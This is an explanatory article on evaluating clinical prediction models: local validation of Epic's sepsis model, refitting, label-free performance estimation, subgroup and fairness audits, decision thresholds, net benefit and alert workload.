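The validation that Epic cited, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covers 227,091 hospital encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each health system had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare the four health systems, the researchers found the cut-off for each at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

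| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis rate before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

On the same patients, the new version outperformed the first at every site and every threshold. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Even so, the four systems would get quite different results from the new version.

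AUROC alone does not predict which system would have the fewest false alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but the share of alerts that were correct (the PPV) was higher at OHSU, where sepsis was more than three times as common. If OHSU had MetroHealth's sepsis rate and kept its own sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would be about 8% instead of 26%.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department. Michigan and OHSU contributed only specialist centres, where patients had more complicated conditions and stayed longer. Longer stays leave more time for false alerts, which lowers per-stay results. Length of stay can explain only part of the difference, because the AUROC still ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 when the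 researchers judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours.

### Why one cut-off cannot serve every hospital

According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic recommended a cut-off of 25 for initial evaluations of the second version. That cut-off would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, where catching 60% required a cut-off of 14. At Emory, it would catch more than 60%, but with more false alerts than a cut-off of 37.

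A score of 25 may not mean the same risk in two hospitals, because the score isn't a probability. Patients with chronic illnesses may have abnormal test results, and therefore higher scores, even without sepsis. Fine-tuning gives each site its own version of the model, which can also change what a score means. A hospital that copies its neighbour's cut-off may therefore get a different sensitivity and number of alerts. The choice of cut-off also depends on the relative harm of misses and false alerts.

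### What the exclusions did

The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet, because the scores vary too much at that stage. The study therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, since they had no usable score. They made up 9.8% to 30.1% of all sepsis cases.

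If those patients count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan, 51% at OHSU, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth. The exclusion is reasonable for judging how well the model forecasts, and doctors may recognise some of these patients without help. But a hospital that expects warnings for about 60% of its sepsis cases would get fewer. It should find out how quickly its laboratory returns blood counts, because that affects how many patients the model can cover.

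The study has two further limits. First, the alerts were live, so they may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that formed part of the definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, so a large effect of this kind is less likely. Second, because all four systems had fine-tuned the model, the results don't show how it would perform in a hospital that installs it unchanged.

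### When local refitting helps

*Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use in geographic contexts* describes a successful fix to a model that predicts which women will return to hospital after giving birth. Its developers used data from New York City, where it had an AUROC of 0.69. In South Carolina and Florida, it ranked women about as well but consistently overstated their risk.

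Adjusting the intercept was enough to correct the calibration. Re-estimating the weight of each input on local data then raised the AUROC to the New York level in South Carolina and slightly above it in Florida. Measuring the effect of a shift is more reliable than guessing its cause. The new states differed from New York most obviously in the distance to the hospital and whether the woman lived in a rural area, but adding these inputs made no notable difference.

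A model that predicts whether treatment will remove all signs of a rectal tumour performed poorly on new patients, even after it was refitted to local data. *Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Rectal Cancer* reports an AUROC of 0.62 in 348 patients, 73 of whom had this response, compared with 0.78 in the original external validation. Refitting the same six inputs to local data gave 0.60 after correction for overfitting. Recalibration made the average prediction match the observed rate, but the predictions then ranged only from about 12% to 31%. The inputs apparently carried too little information about these patients for refitting to help.

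Refitting also takes a lot of data. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for adapting the second sepsis model. At a base rate of 3%, those would include about 1,050 cases of sepsis. Testing the refitted model requires additional, later cases.

### A sepsis model that travelled well

Sepsis Watch is a neural network that Duke University in North Carolina built using patient records from 2014 and 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, so the model still ranked patients very well in another state and several years later.

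An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives results at several cut-offs. At 0.6, the model caught between 82% and 91% of sepsis cases in each of the four departments. Using the same cut-off everywhere therefore worked much better here than it would have for the Epic model, at least for sensitivity. PPV was between 18% and 20% in three departments and 13% in the fourth, a standalone department where only 1% of patients had sepsis.

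That fourth department had the highest AUROC, 0.960. But at a PPV of 20%, the model would catch only 27% of cases there, compared with 61% to 76% in the other departments. Even a model that discriminates well at a new site can be much less useful where the event is rare.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from one health system, and staff at Duke, which developed the model, took part in the study. The researchers also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and looked only at the first 36 hours, when much of the sepsis is already present on arrival. The Epic model also seems to do best on such cases, so the two sets of figures don't show which model is better.

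### Is any model ever validated?

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argued in their 2023 paper *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients and the ways of measuring them differ between places and change over time. A study can show that a model performed well for certain patients in a certain period, but "validated" suggests that it will always do so.

Taken literally, this seems to require a new study for every ward every year. Few organisations could manage that, because a precise test can need thousands of cases. But evidence from elsewhere is still useful. If a model has given similar results in many different hospitals, a very different result in the next one is less likely, and a smaller local test may be enough to check for serious faults. The results for Epic's sepsis models varied enough to change a hospital's decision, so a proper local test is hard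 to avoid in that case.

A local test should contain at least the following:

1. The exact version, settings and cut-off that the organisation intends to use, with any local refitting already finished.
2. Recent, consecutive cases from every site or unit that will use the system, with a count of those that received no usable score.
3. An outcome that reflects the local decision, and a record of whether each alert came before staff had already acted.
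4. The AUROC, a calibration check if staff will see probabilities, and sensitivity, PPV and alerts per day at the chosen cut-off. Each figure needs a confidence interval, and separate results for each site where numbers allow.
5. A comparison of the inputs with the development data, including how often each is missing and how late it arrives.
6. A date for repeating the test, and a list of changes that would bring it forward, such as new laboratory equipment, a merger or a software update.

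The operations team is often the first to hear about the changes in the last item, so it should know whom to tell.

### Estimating performance without outcomes

A local test needs outcomes, and these may take months to arrive or require experts to label each case. Some methods therefore estimate performance from the model's own confidence. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, present a tool for this called MOVAL, designed mainly for medical images. It works roughly as follows:

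1. On labelled cases from the original setting, compare the model's confidence with how often it is right, separately for each answer it can give.
2. Adjust the confidence until the two agree.
3. Apply the same adjustment to unlabelled cases from the new setting.
4. Calculate the expected results from the adjusted probabilities. Average confidence gives the estimated accuracy. For a system that raises alerts, the average probability among the flagged cases gives the estimated PPV. The sum of their probabilities, divided by the sum for all cases, gives the estimated sensitivity.

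MOVAL also repeats the process with several measures of confidence and averages the results.

In the calibration example, the model flagged 1,600 cases at a threshold of 10%. Their predicted probabilities add up to 500 events, so the estimated PPV without any adjustment is 31%. Only 235 events occurred among them, so the true PPV was 15%. If the model had been well calibrated in its original setting, the second step would not have changed the estimate, which would still be twice the true value.

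Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on six tasks. In one, they trained a model on one collection of skin images and applied it to seven collections from other institutions. MOVAL's estimate of the model's accuracy was off by 3.9 percentage points on average, which is close enough to notice a serious failure, while an estimate based on the model's unadjusted confidence was off by 20.8.

Its estimates of other measures were much worse. Across the three classification tasks, the average error was 3.1 points for accuracy, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for PPV. An error of 24 points would make the estimate nearly useless for a sepsis alert whose PPV is between 13% and 26%. Most of the evidence also comes from artificial shifts. Of the 197 shifts in these three tasks, 190 were digital distortions of small everyday images, and only the seven skin collections involved a real change of institution.

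Li and colleagues say that for MOVAL to work, the labels must keep the same meaning and the new cases should come from a similar population with similar patterns of disease. The base rate should preferably be similar too, although they consider MOVAL fairly robust to changes in it. MOVAL suits changes of scanner or imaging protocol that leave the relationship between input and output largely intact. If the relationship between confidence and correctness changes, the adjustment may not work on the new data, and this cannot be reliably detected from unlabelled data. They describe MOVAL as an aid to monitoring that cannot guarantee safe deployment.

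They recommend manual review or extra labelling when the estimate falls below the organisation's acceptance level, when the measures of confidence disagree strongly, or when the estimated base rate is far from the original one. If events are very rare or the base rate has changed, they advise treating the PPV estimate as only a rough guide and checking it on a modest labelled sample. Most of the alert systems discussed here would need that sample. Since there are fewer alerts than cases, staff could start by labelling a random selection of alerts, which is enough to estimate PPV. They could then label a sample of unflagged cases to look for missed events.

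## Which groups and cases does the average hide?

Even a careful local test reports averages, and a good average can include a group for which the system works badly. Suppose a system is right in all of 9,000 cases but in only half of another 1,000. Its overall accuracy is still high:

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%

Good overall calibration can also hide errors that cancel out between groups, as they did in the two clinics. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives the example of 50 men and 50 women, each with a predicted risk of 80% or 20%. With men and women combined, each prediction matches the actual rate. But of the people scored at 80%, the 10 men have a true risk of 40% and the 40 women 90%. Of those scored at 20%, the 40 men have a true risk of 10% and the 10 women 60%. If doctors treat everyone scored above 50%, they will on average make ten wrong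 decisions among the men and ten among the women. Treating every woman and no men would reduce this to eight in each group.

### Choosing groups in advance

Before it sees any results, the team should list the groups it will examine, so that it cannot pick only the ones that suit its case. The list should include groups protected by discrimination law, which commonly covers age, sex, race and disability, though the protected characteristics differ between countries.

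Other groups matter because the predicted event looks different in them or is harder to predict. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, a model that predicted death in hospital had an AUROC of 0.87 for patients with infections, but 0.75 for a group of mostly palliative care patients.

Differences between wards, night shifts, scanners and referral routes are worth checking because they can matter as much as differences between people. For example, the heart looks larger on a chest X-ray taken from front to back than on one taken from back to front. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that detects enlarged hearts and found a sensitivity of 46% on front-to-back images and 59% on back-to-front ones. They also cite a review of medical AI devices approved in the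 United States, which found that age groups were reported for fewer than 19% of devices and race or ethnicity for fewer than 4%.

Checking one attribute at a time can miss problems in groups defined by several attributes, such as older Black women. But ten yes-or-no attributes define about 59,000 groups, if each can be yes, no or ignored. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) notes that researchers believe no efficient method can find the disadvantaged groups in every case. A team therefore has to choose a few combinations in advance and accept that a wider search will be incomplete.

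### Hidden stratification

Some important groups don't correspond to any field in the record. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues coined the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of cases that can affect a model's performance (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019).

A worrying example is a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors were already treating. The model was worse at detecting untreated cases, which can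 be fatal.

Reviewing errors worked here, but a reviewer can easily overlook a rare pattern. Experts can also label finer categories in the test set. When a radiologist did this for a hip fracture model, its sensitivity was 98% overall and 90% for subtle fractures. Labeling only covers categories that somebody thinks of, however. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an algorithm that groups similar images. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the cases in a high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error group. On X-rays of limbs, the algorithm barely separated the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

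Newer methods of this kind are called slice discovery. Bissoto and colleagues used a typical one:

1. A separate image model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers that describe its content.
2. An algorithm combines these numbers with the scores of the model under test and sorts the images into clusters.
3. The team assigns new test images to the clusters and measures performance in each one.
4. The team compares each cluster with the recorded attributes, and experts examine those that remain unexplained.

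Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes. This comparison makes the method look better than it is. The clusters were based partly on the model's scores, and the model had classified almost every image in the worst cluster as positive. That cluster's low accuracy therefore mostly shows that many positive results are wrong, which the PPV would also show. Without that cluster, the range is 76% to 92%, not much wider than for the recorded attributes.

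In one cluster of mostly men with a high body mass index, the model caught only about 10% of enlarged hearts. In another, which included many patients with pacemakers, its accuracy was 76%. Some clusters had no clear explanation, but Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a hospital could still send such cases to a specialist.

### How well do the searches work?

Nobody has a complete list of the groups for which a model fails in real data. Researchers therefore test slice discovery, the search for such groups, on data with known faults, such as the 886 settings described in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025). They usually take the ten cases a method ranks as most typical of a group it has found, and count how many belong to the known bad group. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that recall, the share of the bad group that a method finds, is harder to define because the groups may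 split or merge. A good score on the top ten cases doesn't mean the method has found most of the affected cases.

Simulations give a better idea of how often a search succeeds. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, repeatedly split the cases by whichever attribute shows the clearest mismatch between predicted and observed risk. With 1,000 cases and no fault to find, their method raised a false alarm 4.8% of the time. The method identified the attributes responsible for a fault 6% of the time when the fault inflated the predicted odds by at most 13%, and 92% of the time when it inflated them by up to 65%. *FairTree* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that the existing method SliceLine detected a difference between two equally large groups at most 36.2% of the time.

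Finding no groups on which the system performs badly is only weak evidence against small or moderate faults. Any groups the search does find need to be confirmed on new data, because some will look bad by chance. Neher and Wolfson held back a fifth of the GUSTO-I heart-attack data for this purpose, and many of the patterns they had found reappeared in it. They recommend disregarding groups of fewer than about 50 patients.

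### Why a gap in AUROC can mislead

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) reviews 63 measures for comparing groups. It recommends comparing AUROC together with calibration, including a calibration plot for each group, and also net benefit when there is a clear clinical reason for the threshold. It advises against comparing accuracy.

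The AUROC depends on the mix of cases, as in the specialist clinic example, so calibration should be checked alongside it. Suppose half of the younger patients have a 2% risk, half of the older patients have a 20% risk, and the rest of both groups have a 40% risk. A model that gives every patient the right probability would have an AUROC of 0.79 among the younger patients and 0.62 among the older ones, and no change to the probabilities could close that gap.

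Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model usually performs differently in groups whose risks are distributed differently. They suggest reweighting the whole population to match a group's mix of inputs, then comparing the model's performance on the two. If the gap disappears, the mix of cases can explain it. This does not show that the model is good, because a model that fits certain kinds of cases badly can also pass the check.

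A gap may also have more than one cause. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.87 across age bands as the event rate rose from 27% to 60%. The expected calibration error also rose from 0.10 in the youngest band to 0.17 in the oldest, so the model's probabilities were probably worse for older patients.

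Equal AUROCs across groups can be just as misleading. If a model halved the predicted odds for everyone in one group, the AUROC within that group would not change, but its members would drop down any waiting list that ranked all groups together by the model's scores.

### Sepsis alerts by age

The Tufts study of the second Epic Sepsis Model shows how differently one cut-off can work across ages. Tuttle and colleagues give these per-stay results for a cut-off of 25:

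| | Under 34 | 34–69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 7,647 | 16,485 | 7,808 |
| Stays with sepsis | 54 (0.7%) | 445 (2.7%) | 550 (7.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | 35% | 59% | 67% |
| Specificity | 99% | 91% | 68% |
| PPV | 23% | 16% | 14% |

The model misses about two-thirds of sepsis cases in the youngest patients, even though its AUROC is highest for that group, because few of their scores reach 25. The group had only 54 cases, so the margin of error on its sensitivity is 13 percentage points either way, but even the top of that range is well below the 59% for the middle group.

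Among patients over 69, the model catches more cases but also raises an alert for nearly a third of those without sepsis. The lower AUROC may partly reflect less variation in risk, since many older patients are seriously ill, and longer stays may also contribute. The hospital needs to know two things that the AUROC doesn't show: the model is more likely to miss sepsis in young patients, and wards with many old patients will receive most of the false alerts.

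### When fairness criteria conflict

Even a perfectly calibrated model can have very different error rates in two groups if their base rates differ. Suppose such a model gives everyone a risk of either 10% or 60%, and the organisation flags those at 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored at 10% | 800 | 400 |
| People scored at 60% | 200 | 600 |
| Events | 200 | 400 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
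| Share of non-events flagged | 10% | 40% |

A score means the same thing in both groups, but people in Group B who will not have the event are four times as likely to be flagged. The reason is that the error rates, the PPV and the base rate constrain each other:

share of non-events flagged = sensitivity × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different base rates, the model must flag a different share of non-events in each group, unless the PPV is 100%. In general, a model cannot be calibrated in every group and also have equal error rates unless the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) credits this general result to Chouldechova (2017) and a related version to Kleinberg and colleagues (2016).

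The organisation could reduce Group B's sensitivity to 60% by flagging only 400 of the 600 people scored at 60%. It would then ignore 200 people with the same risk as those it flags, without benefiting anyone in Group A. Even then, it would flag 27% of the non-events in Group B.

The choice of which criterion to put first depends on what a flag does to people. If it brings help, calibration within each group seems the better starting point, because people with the same risk get the same offer. The organisation can then set a minimum sensitivity for every group. Matos and colleagues also favour minimum acceptable performance over parity regardless of the consequences. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) would compare the share of missed cases at a fixed alarm rate for sepsis alerts, because delayed treatment can be fatal.

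If a flag brings a burden, such as a benefits inspection, the fact that 40% of innocent people in Group B are flagged may matter more, and the organisation might accept less efficient targeting to lower that rate. These comparisons don't help if the labels are unfair, as health spending was in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues.

### No gap, or too little data to see one

Results for small groups can be meaningless. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* reports an AUROC of 1.000 and a sensitivity of zero for the same 22 patients under 16, only two of whom had the event.

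Roy and colleagues point out that an audit that finds no disparity can mean three things: there is none, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. A team can check the last possibility by calculating the smallest gap in sensitivity that its test would detect about 80% of the time:

detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(p × (1 − p) × (1 ÷ n₁ + 1 ÷ n₂))

Here p is the overall sensitivity, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of events inside and outside the group. In the example of 10,000 cases with 300 events and a sensitivity of 60%, if the group has 30 of the events, its sensitivity would have to differ from that of the other cases by about 26 points for the gap to be detected. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 210 events in the group, or roughly 70,000 cases in total.

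In the Tufts results, only 77 stays by Black patients involved sepsis, too few to compare sensitivity by race precisely. Sensitivity was 60% for Black patients and 63% for white patients, and Tuttle and colleagues describe performance as similar, but the data are compatible with a sensitivity up to 15 points lower or 8 points higher for Black patients.

Even the most extreme result proves little in a very small group. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues calculate in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) that if a system turns down 90% of all applicants, a group in which everyone is turned down needs at least 35 members for the difference to be statistically significant.

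Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests would use a 0.25% level. This makes real gaps harder to detect, which is a reason to keep the list of planned groups short.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group as unresolved if it shows no significant gap but its sample is too small to tell whether one exists. The team can collect more data, combine similar groups, or look for other evidence, such as which inputs the model uses and how they relate to group membership. The decision maker should see "unresolved" in the results rather than "no difference found".

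### Rare but severe cases

Some failures are so serious that an organisation cannot rely on a random sample to reveal them. If a dangerous condition occurs in one case in 10,000, a random test set of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none, and collecting 100 examples would take about a million cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that serious diseases are often rarer than mild ones, so a model can have a good average while missing the patients at greatest risk.

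A targeted test collects such cases on purpose:

1. Ask experienced staff which missed cases would do the most harm, and look through incident reports and complaints for others.
2. Gather real examples from older records or other sites. Construct cases only where real ones are unavailable, and have an expert check that they are realistic.
3. Add harmless cases that look similar, so that a system cannot pass by flagging everything.
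4. Write down the correct response to each case before running the system.
5. Report the results for each type of case separately, and investigate every dangerous miss.

Such a test uses an artificial mix of cases, so its accuracy and PPV don't measure performance in everyday use. Its sensitivity is informative if the examples are realistic. Even then, by the rule of three, a system that catches all 60 examples of a condition could miss up to about 5% of cases of that condition in practice.

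## Where should the decision threshold be set, and is acting on the model worth it?

A system can catch all 60 cases of a dangerous condition just because its threshold is so low that it flags half the patients on the ward. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more cases, so whoever sets it is deciding how many false alerts are worth accepting to catch one more case. Test data can show what would happen at each threshold, but not which result is preferable.

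### From the costs of errors to a threshold

Suppose a case has a probability p of being an event. Let B be the benefit of acting on an event instead of missing it, and H the harm of acting on a non-event instead of leaving it alone. Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected harm:

p × B ≥ (1 − p) × H

The threshold t is the probability at which the two sides are equal:

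t = H ÷ (H + B), which is the same as t ÷ (1 − t) = H ÷ B

At a threshold of 10%, H ÷ B is one ninth, so the organisation accepts up to nine false alerts for each event it catches. At a threshold of 20%, it accepts up to four.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. The authors estimate that 95% of women whose cancer goes undetected die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is detected and treated and 5% of those who have surgery for a benign tumour. The benefit of detecting a cancer is 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points and the harm of unnecessary surgery is 5, so the threshold is 5 ÷ (80 + 5), or about 6%.

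The threshold also depends on how well the action works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a hypothetical drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. Among patients with a 10% risk of heart attack, the drug would prevent a heart attack in 1% and cause the side effect in 1%, so the threshold for treatment is a 10% risk. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

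Developers often let software pick the threshold that optimises some statistic, which implicitly assumes a ratio of harms. For example, minimising total errors treats a miss and a false alert as equally bad. Wynants and colleagues found that this gave a threshold of 31% for ADNEX. Per 1,000 women in their data, raising the threshold from 6% to 31% would avoid about 140 unnecessary operations but miss about 41 more cancers. If missing one cancer is as bad as 16 unnecessary operations, the higher threshold does more harm than good.

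The formula assumes calibrated probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues also searched their ADNEX data for the cut-off that does the least total harm when a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive. In theory it should be 10%, but the search gave 6%, partly because the model understated risk in these patients, and 15% after recalibration. The 15% result suggests that chance strongly affects such searches, even with 894 women.

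A threshold can also remain in use after the model it was meant for has been replaced. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital warning system with a fixed threshold of 0.72, which supposedly optimized a common statistic. Only 621 of 160,748 test windows reached that threshold, and the system caught 4.3% of the windows that preceded a deterioration.

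### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the same exchange rate to combine true and false alerts in one number:

net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of cases, and t is the threshold probability. The system in the 10,000-case example raises 180 true alerts and 582 false ones. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.018 − 0.0582 ÷ 9, or about 0.0115. Catching about 115 events per 10,000 cases with no false alerts would have the same net benefit.

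A system should do better than both acting on everyone and acting on no one, the two policies that need no model. Acting on no one always has a net benefit of zero.

| Threshold | False alerts accepted per caught event | Net benefit of the system | Net benefit of acting on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.0174 | 0.0202 |
| 2% | 49 | 0.0168 | 0.0102 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0149 | −0.0211 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.0115 | −0.0778 |
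| 23.6% | 3.2 | 0 | −0.2700 |
| 25% | 3 | −0.0014 | −0.2933 |

The system's net benefit reaches zero at a threshold of 23.6%, which is its PPV. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* shows that net benefit always reaches zero when the threshold equals the PPV. Using the system is better than acting on no one exactly when its PPV exceeds the threshold, and better than acting on everyone exactly when the event rate among unflagged cases is below the threshold. That rate is 120 ÷ 9,238, or 1.3%, so the system is worth using if the organisation's threshold is between 1.3% and 23.6%.

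The alerts in this example are fixed, but when a model gives probabilities, changing the threshold also changes who is flagged. Poor calibration can then make the model harmful. At a threshold of 20%, the model that overstated risk in the calibration example flags 1,600 cases, of which 235 are events. Its net benefit is −0.011, so the organisation would do better to ignore it. After correction, it flags 600 cases and has a net benefit of 0.004.

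Net benefit is also useful when other measures disagree. *Decision curve analysis* compares two models of prostate cancer risk, one of which had the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. According to Vickers and colleagues, one of the two models did worse than giving a biopsy to every man with a raised blood marker, because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

### Reading a decision curve

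A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for the model and one for each of the two simple policies. To read one:

1. Agree on a reasonable range of thresholds with people who know the consequences, before looking at the curve.
2. Within that range, check whether the model's line is above both of the others.
3. Turn the gap into cases. A gap of 0.01 is worth one extra caught event per 100 cases, with no extra false alerts.
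4. If the current practice is to act on everyone, multiply the gap by (1 − t) ÷ t. This gives the number of unnecessary actions avoided per case, with no extra misses.

In a hypothetical study of prostate biopsy by Vickers and colleagues, the model has the highest net benefit at every threshold above about 2% or 3%. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancer.

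Vickers and colleagues warn against using the decision curve to choose the threshold. If a model does best at thresholds between 30% and 40%, that does not mean patients should wait until their risk reaches 30% to be treated. Results at thresholds outside the reasonable range are irrelevant. *The predictive value of machine learning for the response to anti-TNF-α therapy*, a review of 29 studies on Crohn's disease, found that 16 included a decision curve, and that one of these curves ran from 5% to 95% although only 10% to 50% made clinical sense.

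Statisticians disagree about whether decision curves need confidence intervals. Vickers and colleagues argue that a person choosing between two bus routes should take the one with the shorter average time, even if the difference is not statistically significant. That reasoning works when someone must choose now, but an organisation can often postpone a deployment to collect more data, and a confidence interval helps it judge whether the delay is worthwhile. For the system in the table, the 95% interval at a threshold of 10% is roughly 0.009 to 0.014. With only 1,000 cases, it would be about 0.003 to 0.020.

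### The 2025 guidance

The final version of *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and 13 colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) assesses 32 measures against two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that it doesn't favour wrong probabilities over correct ones, as accuracy can. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or weigh false positives and false negatives by their consequences, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures meet both criteria and 14 meet one.

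The only measure that meets neither is F1, which is popular in machine learning:

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

FN is the number of missed events. F1 does not include the non-events that a system classifies correctly, so it depends on which outcome the evaluator calls the event. The system in the 10,000-case example has an F1 of 0.34, but the same results would give an F1 of 0.96 if the evaluator treated non-events as the outcome to detect.

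The guidance recommends reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the scores, and net benefit with a decision curve. Of these four, only net benefit weighs errors by their consequences. The guidance advises against accuracy and F1. Sensitivity and specificity are acceptable as descriptive measures if evaluators report both, and so are PPV and NPV.

In the case study, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women at a threshold of 10%. Of the women flagged, 414 had cancer and 164 did not. The model missed another 20 cancers. The researchers then recalibrated the model.

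| At a threshold of 10% | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 98% |
| Specificity | 64% | 42% |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Correcting the model's probabilities was very slightly worthwhile, although it greatly lowered accuracy and F1. The corrected model found about 13 more cancers but flagged about 105 more benign tumours, or about eight for each extra cancer. Choosing a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine more flagged benign tumours for each extra cancer found.

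Almost half of these women had cancer, so extensive surgery for all of them would already have a net benefit of 0.428. The model's net benefit is 0.443, an advantage of about 0.014. That is still a substantial gain, equivalent to sparing 13 of every 100 women unnecessary extensive surgery without missing any cancers.

### How many alerts can staff handle?

Net benefit assumes that somebody acts on every alert. Whether they can depends on two figures that are easy to calculate:

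alerts per shift = cases scored per shift × share flagged

number needed to evaluate = 1 ÷ PPV

If a team scores 200 cases in a shift, the system in the 10,000-case example raises about 15 alerts, and staff must check about four alerts for each event they find. If they have time to check only ten, and choose them without regard to the score, they lose about a third of the net benefit. Singh, Shah and Vickers (*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, 2023) call what remains the realised net benefit. They show how a limit such as three free intensive-care beds reduces it, and how converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients can recover some of the loss.

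*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that developers agree an alert budget with clinical staff before training a model. In its example, a 20-bed intensive-care unit scores each patient six times a day, so flagging 5% of the 120 scores would produce six alerts a day. If staff will accept only two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be useful, the system may flag at most 1.7% of scores and needs a PPV of at least 33%. A budget also allows a fair comparison between systems. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* sets its model to raise alarms no more often than each competitor, then compares how many of the observations before an arrest each system flags.

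The extra alerts from a lower threshold should be evaluated separately, because they are usually less accurate than the rest. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* considered an additional alarm rule for a 24-bed ward. Every ten days, the rule would detect about one more event and raise 14 more alarms, 13 of them false. By the reasoning above, the rule is worth adding only if the ward's threshold is below about 7%.

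Merging repeated alerts about one patient can greatly reduce the workload, and in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion* it cut the workload about tenfold. But muting alerts can remove useful ones, as it did in the simulation with the second Epic Sepsis Model, so a team should measure sensitivity again afterwards.

When staff can handle only k cases, the simplest rule is to give them the k cases with the highest scores. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out that with k fixed, every extra true positive replaces one false positive and removes one miss. Net benefit, PPV and sensitivity among the top k therefore always rank models in the same order, and nobody has to agree on how to weigh false positives against misses to find the best model.

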